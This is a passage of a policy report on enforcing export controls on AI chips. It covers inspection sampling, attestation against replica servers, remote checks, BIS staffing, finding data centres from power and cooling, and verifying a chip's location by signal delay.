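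A thorough inspection of a data centre would start with documents. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the company supplies its licence, a list of serial numbers, shipping records, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then count the equipment, check the serial numbers of a random sample against the list and take photographs that record the time and place. They report any discrepancy to BIS, which can use the results when planning the next visit or renewing a licence.

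Inspectors need a reliable list of equipment to compare with what they see, and BIS often doesn't have one. Its licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over time, not what it should have today. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory log. BIS has required one, with reports twice a year, from companies in its Data Center Validated End User programme, which gives approved data centres easier access to controlled chips. Extending that requirement to all holders of controlled accelerators would be a fairly cheap improvement.

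An inspector usually has to open a server to see a card. An eight-GPU server has a label on the outside, but its modules are inside the case under heat sinks or cold plates. Racks are the easiest to count and contain the most hardware. Their compute trays slide out, but the operator may have to interrupt a customer's work to let the inspector look at one. An inspector with a day on site will therefore be tempted to count racks instead of checking what is inside them.

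### How many machines to check

Inspectors can learn a good deal from a sample. Suppose that a company should have 1,000 accelerators but 100 of them have gone. If an inspector picks 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are present is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 871/971 ≈ 0.04

so the inspector finds at least one gap about 96 times in 100. The same hardware in rack-scale form fills 14 cabinets, few enough to check them all. The following table gives the sample needed for about the same certainty when the inspector counts other units.

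| Unit the inspector checks | Number that should be there | Number missing | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Eight-GPU servers | 125 | 12 | 28 |
| Compute trays in racks | 252 | 25 | 29 |
| Whole racks | 14 | 1 | 14 |

The sample size hardly changes between 125 servers and 1,000 accelerators, because it depends mainly on the share that is missing. Checking a large site this way is therefore not much harder than checking a small one. Racks make the check simpler only if someone has removed a whole rack. If 25 trays are missing from 14 racks, fewer than two per rack on average, all 14 racks are still in place and an inspector who counts them will find nothing wrong. The inspector has to look at about 29 trays, which is no fewer than the number of servers they would have to check.

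Small losses are much harder to find. If ten of the 1,000 accelerators are missing, a sample of 30 finds a gap only about 26 times in 100, and the inspector would have to check roughly 275 to find one 96 times in 100. In racks, ten accelerators would be two or three trays. Missing a loss of that size at one site may be acceptable if the control aims to stop large clusters, but the same loss at a hundred sites would add up to 1,000 accelerators.

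The calculation also assumes that the inspector, not the host, chooses the sample, and can tell a real accelerator from something that resembles one.

### Labels, replicas and working chips

The second assumption failed in the Supermicro case, if the allegations about the replica servers are right. An inspector checking serial numbers would have found no gaps, whether they checked 30 replicas or all of them. According to the indictment excerpted in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the Commerce Department's check took place in December 2025, about four months after the company's own audit. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so inspectors could not rely on the people they met either.

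Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of company representatives against names submitted in advance, examine labels for signs of tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They would use serial numbers for a first screening and confirm the results with attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs. The inspector's computer sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A counterfeiter can print a serial number on a replica, but the replica can't produce a valid signature without the key.

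A correct signature shows that a genuine chip replied, but it does not alone show that the chip is in the machine in front of the inspector. The inspector therefore has to make the connection at that machine rather than accept a result on the owner's screen. Older hardware may lack the signing function. Nvidia introduced it for data-centre accelerators with the Hopper generation, so an inspector of A100s would have to use a cruder test, such as timing a known calculation.

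Attestation also requires the chip to be switched on, which is harder with larger hardware. An ordinary workstation can power a card. Few warehouses can power an eight-GPU server without preparation, although an inspector could have a sample of the servers tested at a data centre. A rack can't be tested in an ordinary warehouse because its trays run only in the cabinet, which needs liquid cooling and far more power than a server. An enforcer would do well to treat a stored rack as unconfirmed until its owner has installed it, and could set an installation deadline in the licence.

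A rack is easier to check once it is installed. All 72 accelerators share the same power and network, so an inspector with access to the management system can request a signature from each without opening anything. This would reveal a missing or dead tray behind a closed door, whereas counting cabinets would show only that 14 frames are in the room.

### Checking again from a distance

A successful visit is little evidence of what happens after the inspectors leave. In the scheme that The Information reported in 2025, smugglers allegedly dismantled data centres after inspectors had approved them. Repeated visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest three ways to check again without sending anyone.

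In remote video inspection, cameras stay in the data centre and an auditor watches their video over an encrypted connection. Each camera has a digital certificate that identifies it. Each is also within view of at least one other, so anyone who interferes with it is recorded by the other camera. The idea comes partly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. The main danger is fake video, which AI can now generate in real time. The auditor can guard against it by asking staff to do something unexpected on camera, or by adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment without relying on the video.

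Fixed cameras work well for monitoring racks. A rack cannot leave a room unnoticed if the cameras work, and removing a tray takes a technician long enough to be seen. Cameras also work for servers that stay in their racks, though many more machines have to remain in view. They are nearly useless for tracking individual chips because they show only the outside of the case. They also cover only the sites where someone has installed them. Similarly, the IAEA's inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities, and the agency failed to detect the country's secret weapons programme.

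In a walkthrough, a company employee carries the camera, and the auditor says where to go and what to open. The auditor may name a rack, ask for the serial numbers of a random sample, or have the employee hold up a code to show that the video is live. A walkthrough can show the inside of servers and trays, which fixed cameras can't, and needs no permanent equipment. But the employee works for the company being inspected. The auditor will also find it harder to judge over video whether a board is real, so an attestation check would be at least as useful here as in person.

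Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending inspectors to their owners. BIS would keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners, choose a few chips at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office by an established courier. Because the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. Staff would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

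The registry does not exist, and completing it would require the cooperation of foreign resellers and governments. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But at that rate, a site with 1,000 accelerators would replace only four or five a year for faults, while a sample of 30 would require 30 removals. The requests would add little to existing replacements only if BIS asked each owner for very few chips and drew its conclusions from the whole population.

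The study also covers only hardware that lets a technician remove a single accelerator. An H200 card slides out of its slot, and H100s and B200s in eight-GPU servers are modules on a baseboard. In the GB200 NVL72, the accelerators sit in pairs on Superchip boards, with two boards to a tray. An owner asked for one accelerator would have to send at least two, and would probably have to take four out of service. A whole tray's share of a $3 million rack would be about $170,000. The technician must also disconnect the coolant, and any job that uses the whole rack has to stop or move. Return requests therefore work well for cards, adequately for modules, and poorly for racks.

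Embassy staff would need to tell a real chip from a replica. They could plug a card into a suitable computer and request an attestation, but they would need a compatible baseboard to switch on a module, and the right tray, with power and cooling, to switch on a Superchip. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A shared test laboratory in the region would make more sense than equipping every embassy, though the chip would have to travel farther and its owner would be without it for longer.

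### Advance warning

Several of these methods are much less useful if the owner knows when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this objection to a bill that Congress may attach to the annual defence legislation. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose, among other measures, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

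Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched. The word "periodic" does not require fixed dates, and the Commerce Department could require short notice in its own rules. A draft on the House Rules Committee's website has the same wording. BIS's current practice strengthens the objection. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS specialists notify foreign governments, companies or both before a check, and officers arrange the visit with them. American officials cannot enter buildings in another country at will, so some notice to the host government is probably unavoidable.

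Notice to the company is easier to limit. A licence could require the owner to keep an up-to-date inventory and site map on file with BIS, so that inspectors would not reveal a visit by asking for them. The inspector could also wait until arrival to name the machines in the sample. Advance warning probably helps a dishonest owner less with racks than with servers, because installing and connecting a liquid-cooled rack takes longer than putting a server on a shelf. Inspectors lose this advantage if they do not ask to see the rack running.

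### Staff and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These figures cover every kind of controlled good, and the report gives no separate count for AI chips. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported 12 such officers in June of that year, or about 135 checks each, more than one every two working days. At that pace an officer has time to visit a company and look at its equipment, but hardly enough to test 29 trays.

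The choice of sites is another weak point. The audit found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and that one looked back 12 months while another went back as far as five years. Tim Fist, who worked with Grunewald on the CNAS smuggling estimate, told Reuters that BIS had "no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips were overseas. A registry of serial numbers would help BIS choose targets even if it never asked for a chip back.

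The agency has grown since then. In his July testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. The whole enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the year, and the request for 2027 was 669 positions and $301 million. The $122 million is less than a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of the Supermicro scheme. Mondaq puts the entire agency's budget at $235 million, with a request for $450 million. At the 2025 pace per officer, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 checks a year, although new staff need training and the extra time might be better spent on more thorough inspections.

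More funding would not solve all of BIS's staffing problems. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one year at a time. Avellar and Grunewald expect a staff shortage even if Congress grants the full request, so they want BIS to accredit private auditors who could inspect data centres and report to it. No such scheme exists yet. Private auditors could make far more visits than 65 officials, but someone has to pay them, and auditors who depend on exporters or data centres for work have a reason to inspect less carefully. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and having its own staff repeat a small random sample of their inspections.

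## Using power and cooling needs to check where systems can run

BIS has few inspectors, so it helps to know which buildings are worth visiting. Most buildings lack the electricity and cooling to run a large number of accelerators. Before export, a seller can check whether the buyer's site could run the accelerators ordered. After a diversion, an agency can look for sites that could be running the missing hardware.

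### The power that 1,000 accelerators need

One thousand accelerators fill 14 GB200 NVL72 cabinets. At a commonly quoted 120 kilowatts each, the cabinets draw

14 × 120 kW = 1,680 kW, or about 1.7 megawatts (MW)

Supermicro's slightly higher figures of 125 to 135 kilowatts give 1.75 to 1.9 MW. The same number of B200s fills 125 eight-GPU servers. Nvidia lists a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts for its own model, the DGX B200, so the servers draw

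125 × 14.3 kW ≈ 1,790 kW, or about 1.8 MW

The two totals differ by less than the range of published figures for the rack, so an enforcer looking for 1,000 accelerators should expect about the same load in either form.

The building needs more power than its servers use. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from public evidence. Its *Methodology* adds 14 per cent to the servers' power for other computing equipment, then multiplies the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for other operators, mainly to allow for cooling and electrical losses at peak. On that basis, 1,000 accelerators need a site with 2.5 to 2.9 MW.

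Rack-scale design changes the density. The 14 cabinets stand on about 9 square metres of floor, not counting the aisles. A cabinet in a non-AI data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A hall with 180 such cabinets has enough electricity in total for either order. It could take the servers, one to a cabinet, with fairly modest changes, but it would need new wiring and pipes to deliver 130 kilowatts to a single cabinet and remove that much heat. The rack's form therefore helps an enforcer who can ask about a particular room, but not one who can only measure the whole building from outside.

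### Asking before export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs for sellers. One is a data centre that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the infrastructure to operate the hardware, such as power, cooling capacity or physical space. Several others apply when there may be no data centre. The installation address may be unknown, a customer may give only a home address for more chips than one person could use, or the recipient may be a freight forwarder or mail centre with no need for so many chips.

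For new customers, BIS recommends that the seller get a written attestation from the data centre that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the type of server on order. BIS also calls it best practice for the supplier to visit the site or send an independent certified auditor. These steps are recommendations rather than licence conditions, but a seller who ignores a warning sign may later have trouble denying that it knew of a diversion.

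Some of the alleged buyers in the smuggling cases would have struggled to answer these questions. Neither the supposed property company in the Florida case nor the shipping companies that paid EarthMade would normally have an electricity contract for hundreds of AI servers. In the Supermicro case, the replicas stood in a rented warehouse. A thousand real B200 servers would draw about 14 MW, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. Asking about the power supply would have cost less than an audit, although the buyer could still have said the machines were in storage until a data centre was ready.

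The test is much weaker against a buyer that has a real data centre. The sites in The Information's report would have passed it until the smugglers allegedly dismantled them. An attestation covers only what a building could run on the day it is signed. Electricity bills would provide an ongoing check, but the BIS guidance does not call for them. At full load, 1,000 accelerators and the equipment around them use roughly 2 gigawatt-hours a month, so a site whose bills stay far below that is worth visiting, although low use does not prove wrongdoing because many owners take months to find customers.

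A seller can also use satellite images to check whether a data centre has been built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a developer's announcements about a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In an April 2025 press release, the developer said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", and nobody accuses it of diverting chips. But a supplier with an order for delivery that summer could have seen that the site was not ready to run them. A recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, compared with $3 million for a rack.

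In the guidance, BIS also says that data centres able to run 10 MW or more of these servers merit additional scrutiny, because they may give Chinese companies access to large numbers of chips for training AI models. The hardware may serve customers of concern without leaving the data centre, whereas too little power at a site suggests that the hardware will go somewhere else.

That 10 MW figure now looks high. Under the November 2026 rule, about 330 B200s are enough to make a data centre's computing power "significant", and they need a site of only 0.8 to 1 MW. A 10 MW site can run 3,500 to 4,000 B200s, even if the 10 MW also has to cover cooling and other overheads. A seller that applies extra scrutiny only to sites above 10 MW would therefore miss many sites that the newer rule covers.

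### Whether cooling equipment is a bottleneck

Government controls on cooling equipment would achieve little against diverted racks, even if the racks cannot run without liquid cooling. A rack-scale system arrives with its cold plates installed, and some versions have a coolant distribution unit in the cabinet. The owner has to add pipes, pumps and a way to release the heat outdoors. Two of Supermicro's 1.3 MW coolant units would be enough for all 14 cabinets in the example. Much of the other equipment is the same kind used to cool factories and hospitals.

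The specialised parts also come from many more companies than accelerators do. Vertiv of the United States, Schneider Electric of France and Delta Electronics of Taiwan make coolant distribution units. Makers of cold plates include Boyd of the United States and two Taiwanese companies, Asia Vital Components and Auras. China has its own suppliers. Envicool, based in Shenzhen, makes coolant units and other liquid-cooling parts, and Inspur, Sugon and Huawei sell liquid-cooled computers. A foreign embargo on cooling parts might raise costs or delay some projects in China, but it would be very unlikely to leave buyers there unable to cool their racks.

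Buyers can also avoid liquid cooling. Scher and Thiergart noted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that some H100s were air-cooled, and they thought it plausible that high-performance chips would continue to be. That has held for two more generations, since server makers sell air-cooled eight-GPU machines with B200s and B300s. The building still has to remove the same amount of heat, but it can use air conditioning.

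The next generation may be different, because Nvidia has announced its eight-GPU Rubin server as a liquid-cooled machine. If no air-cooled version follows, a seller will be able to ask every buyer of Nvidia's newest data-centre accelerators about their site's coolant supply, even those who want only eight. The change won't affect machines already in use.

Cooling equipment is more promising as a source of leads. If a company orders two megawatt-scale coolant units for an address with no declared AI hardware, it has done nothing illegal, but BIS or a partner government would have reason to ask what the units are for. This works best for liquid-cooled racks, since almost any large building might need air conditioning.

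### Estimating power from satellite images

Epoch AI looks for three features that together set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into heat removed per unit, and two formulas give the power:

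computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power draw = computing power draw × ratio of total to computing power at peak

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit for the same towers corresponds to about 212 MW.

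Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI says that the real capacity of a cooling unit could in theory be half or twice what its model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but it had tuned the model partly on those cases. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates of the power used for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 50 MW, this implies a one-in-five chance that the real figure is outside the range of 36 to 70 MW. The Federation of American Scientists used the same method to estimate the capacity of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

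Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet such a building can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as power per rack rises, so large sites should become somewhat easier to recognise.

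### The smallest site that a search can find

Finding an unknown data centre is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then consults satellite images and permits. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It says the database is missing many sites below 100 MW, which could together add significant capacity. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could reliably find even the largest data centres from satellite images without knowing where to look.

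*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 MW or more. This estimate is based on one test of an automatic classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A site for 1,000 B200s would need less capacity than the largest of those four.

They attribute the limit to cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and operators of smaller sites buy the same equipment as everybody else. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. The table combines these findings with the power per B200 calculated above.

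| Site's total power | B200s it could run | Cooling visible from outside | Who else has a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 3,500–4,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 data centres or more, bitcoin mines, factories |
| 1 MW | about 350–400 | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Thousands of data centres, hospitals, cold stores |
| 0.1 MW | about 35–40 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

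The data-centre count in the top row is a 2023 estimate with a 70 per cent confidence interval, and it probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The 10 MW limit is also provisional, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one study cannot show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But their figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered clusters equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

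The diversions in the court cases are mostly at the low end of this range, where sites are hard to detect. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case would draw about 1 MW if they were all in one building, or perhaps 1.5 MW with cooling and other equipment. The servers in the Supermicro case, with 8,000 or more accelerators, could need 20 MW. A satellite might detect a site of that size, but only if one buyer installed the whole consignment in one place.

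### Thermal images and electricity records

Ordinary satellite images show how much cooling equipment a site has, but not whether it is running. Infrared imaging can show this by detecting heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called it particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but the best public examples so far are of sites whose locations were already known.

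The London company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The image was already old, because it came from a satellite whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW mine in Rockdale. If that is the mine in the image, it uses roughly 250 times as much power as the site in the worked example. A replacement satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. Nobody has published a test of the smallest data centre it can pick out. In its images, a bitcoin mine would probably look much like an AI data centre of the same power.

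Thermal images may be more useful for checking a site the enforcer already knows. *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, a post by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 showed a finished building with all its cooling equipment in place, but a thermal review concluded that it was not operating. If a licence listed several thousand accelerators as running in such a building, a cold roof would be a good reason to look for them.

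Electricity records are harder to get than satellite images, because a utility has to hand over its customers' data. The government of Malaysia or Singapore could arrange that for sites on its own territory, but an American agency has no such access in China. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that states might obtain grid data through espionage. AI data centres have a high load that hardly changes between day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses. Utility records also leave out electricity that a site generates itself, and Colossus, for example, has its own gas turbines.

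Combining the methods helps because they fail for different reasons. A building whose electricity bill is normal for its type may still have too many chillers, or the reverse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless classes satellite images as a less robust supplement to methods such as monitoring devices on the hardware, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses satellite images in a supporting role, to check what states have told it and to plan its inspections.

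### Diverted chips in a lawful data centre

Someone who buys diverted accelerators can run them in a commercial data centre rather than a secret building. China has a large, lawful data-centre industry that uses Chinese accelerators, Nvidia chips imported before the controls or under licence, and many ordinary servers. The GB300 rack that a company pledged to a bank was reportedly in a commercial data centre in Shanghai.

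A thousand diverted accelerators add about 2 MW to a data centre's computing load. At a 50 MW site, that is 4 per cent, far less than the error in Epoch AI's estimates. The increase would be even smaller if the operator removed older machines to make room. An observer also cannot tell from the number of rooftop fans or the temperature of the walls who made the chips or how they got there.

Epoch AI's method for estimating the number of chips can't help with this either. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a data centre contains, it infers the type from what the owner is known to have bought around that time. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened in spring 2025 contains B200s. This approach is sensible for measuring the industry, but it assumes that the chips in the building match the owner's known purchases, which is what an export enforcer needs to check.

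Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and using the search for data centres as a supplement. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret site. They also cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. That share has surely fallen since, but inspectors who visited every building with enough power would still spend much of their time in places with no accelerators. Some governments would also refuse these inspections, because the sites would include data centres that run their classified networks.

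This argument assumes a state that is determined to cheat on a treaty and can hide a power supply. A reseller in Southeast Asia with a few hundred servers is a much weaker opponent, so it is still useful to ask whether its customer has a site that can run them.

Detecting computing sites from outside by their power and cooling needs will get harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing power that needs a 1 MW site today would need only about 250 kW in three years, which is similar to the power use of a supermarket or office block.

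## Verifying a chip's location by signal delay

Delay-based location verification uses evidence from the accelerator itself. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the accelerator a message over the internet and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the accelerator is close to the server. By comparison, a search for buildings with enough power and cooling can miss small sites and cannot tell diverted chips from lawful ones.

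Brass and Aarne proposed the method for export controls in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found it much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to be useful to an enforcer. GPS signals also often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

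### From a reply time to a distance

The method relies on attestation, the same signing function that lets an inspector tell a working chip from a replica. The landmark server sends the chip a number, times how long the number takes to come back signed with the chip's secret key, and then checks the signature. The number is unpredictable, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back:

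greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, and each further millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The table applies this to a landmark server in Singapore.

| Round trip | The chip is within | What the enforcer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | It is in or near Singapore, but could be in Malaysia or Indonesia |
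| 5 ms | 500 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It could be in Jakarta |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | It is not in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | It could be in Shanghai |

Each limit is a circle around the server, and national borders run through the circles. This is a problem if a licence names one data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, but not if the only question is whether a chip has gone to China. Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles, but they will not identify a building.

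The check can also show only that a chip is near a server, not that it is far away. If a round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, and the enforcer can't tell which from this server alone. A rule requiring the check would therefore have to specify what an owner must do when the replies are too slow to settle the matter.

### Why real networks loosen the bound

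Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server. A round trip through a straight fibre would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables follow roads and coastlines, so the route might be 450 km each way, and the round trip would then take 4.5 milliseconds. Switching equipment might add another 1.5 milliseconds, and the chip might need 2 milliseconds to sign the number. The server then measures 8 milliseconds, and the enforcer can conclude only that the chip is within 800 km.

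These figures are illustrative, but every real measurement also overstates the distance. An enforcer can remove some of the excess by repeating the challenge and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion slows some replies more than others. It can also subtract signing time, but only the shortest time the chip could need, because subtracting the average would sometimes make the circle too small to include the chip. The cable's detour is harder to correct for because the network's operator may be the only one who knows the route.

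How much this matters depends on where the chip is. In Singapore, the chip in the example could take another 10 milliseconds to reply and still pass the test for China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a reply from a chip there would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds. A landmark server in the same city might receive a reply that quickly, but one in another country could not.

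A capable opponent could evade the check, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine it with a central registry of where each chip belongs and a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries. The scheme also depends on the keys staying secret, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical traits instead.

The technology is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the low-level software stored in the chip's hardware) would cost under $1 million to develop, and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even 500 would cost no more per year than buying about 25 eight-GPU servers. IAPS estimated that the original proposal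 would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate cannot include a dedicated landmark network, since 100 servers would cost more than twice as much in the first year alone.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's fleet software

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, using ordinary cloud servers rented from Google as landmarks. According to Transformer, this suggests that an enforcer could save time and money by using existing infrastructure. The demonstration does not show how well the method would work across millions of chips on networks of varying quality.

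According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a similar way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and Blackwell chips will reportedly be the first to have it. The news came out in December 2025, when Nvidia also announced new software for managing large numbers of GPUs.

Nvidia described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that monitors GPU usage, configuration and errors. The software can read this information but cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. Nvidia also said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A software location check would be compatible with that statement, because the signing key is already in the chip for other purposes.

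Nvidia now has the product on general release as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each computer that contains GPUs. The agent sends readings such as power, temperature and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud service. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. A dashboard shows customers their machines worldwide, sorted into "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same location.

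On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software also uses attestation. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate held on the device, and sends them to an Nvidia service. The service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on request. A pass means the GPU is genuine and nobody has altered its configuration.

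Nvidia's post on the release does not mention timing replies or estimating distances. Attestation identifies the chip, and the compute zone records where the customer enrolled it, but neither measures location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says the tool could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

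On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia can insist on this with companies that depend on it for their next delivery, but it has much less leverage over someone who buys a single batch of servers from a reseller.

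### CSET's assessment

The main independent study is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen call the method ping-based location verification and compare it with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other electronic ways of locating a chip. These include GPS and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

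They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods aren't secure enough, and some also aren't accurate or verifiable enough. By that standard, Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, looks more like inventory software than a location check. It would need the timing measurement to qualify.

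To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. This result does not appear to depend on a single favourable assumption, but a real programme might run into problems that none of the scenarios includes.

CSET expects the cost of the method to be "feasible but non-trivial" and says that "significant shortcomings" limit the value of location checks and have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald are more confident and rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspections. Both groups would use inspections to follow up on the timing results.

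According to CSET, a chip that fails the check gives investigators a lead, and smugglers have to spend money to get around the system. The extra expense should deter some smugglers, though Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much.

BIS would struggle to investigate every chip that stopped checking in. If a million accelerators abroad had to check in and failed as often as those at the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 4,500 would stop every year for innocent reasons, more than twice the number of end-use checks that BIS completed in the 2025 fiscal year. Owners would therefore have to report chip failures, and BIS would do best to look for groups of chips that stopped at around the same time. A single chip that stops checking in is probably broken, but 600 in the same month would be worth sending someone to investigate.

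CSET also recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip belongs and check that it is there, even after several resales. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET says BIS should at first let companies use any adequate method, and could decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

CSET prefers to have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's scheme relies on its own servers, and Avellar and Grunewald would also have the chipmakers set up the network. CSET's arrangement seems safer for an enforcer, because a company that makes its money from selling chips has some reason not to look too hard for diverted ones.

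### Which hardware can reply

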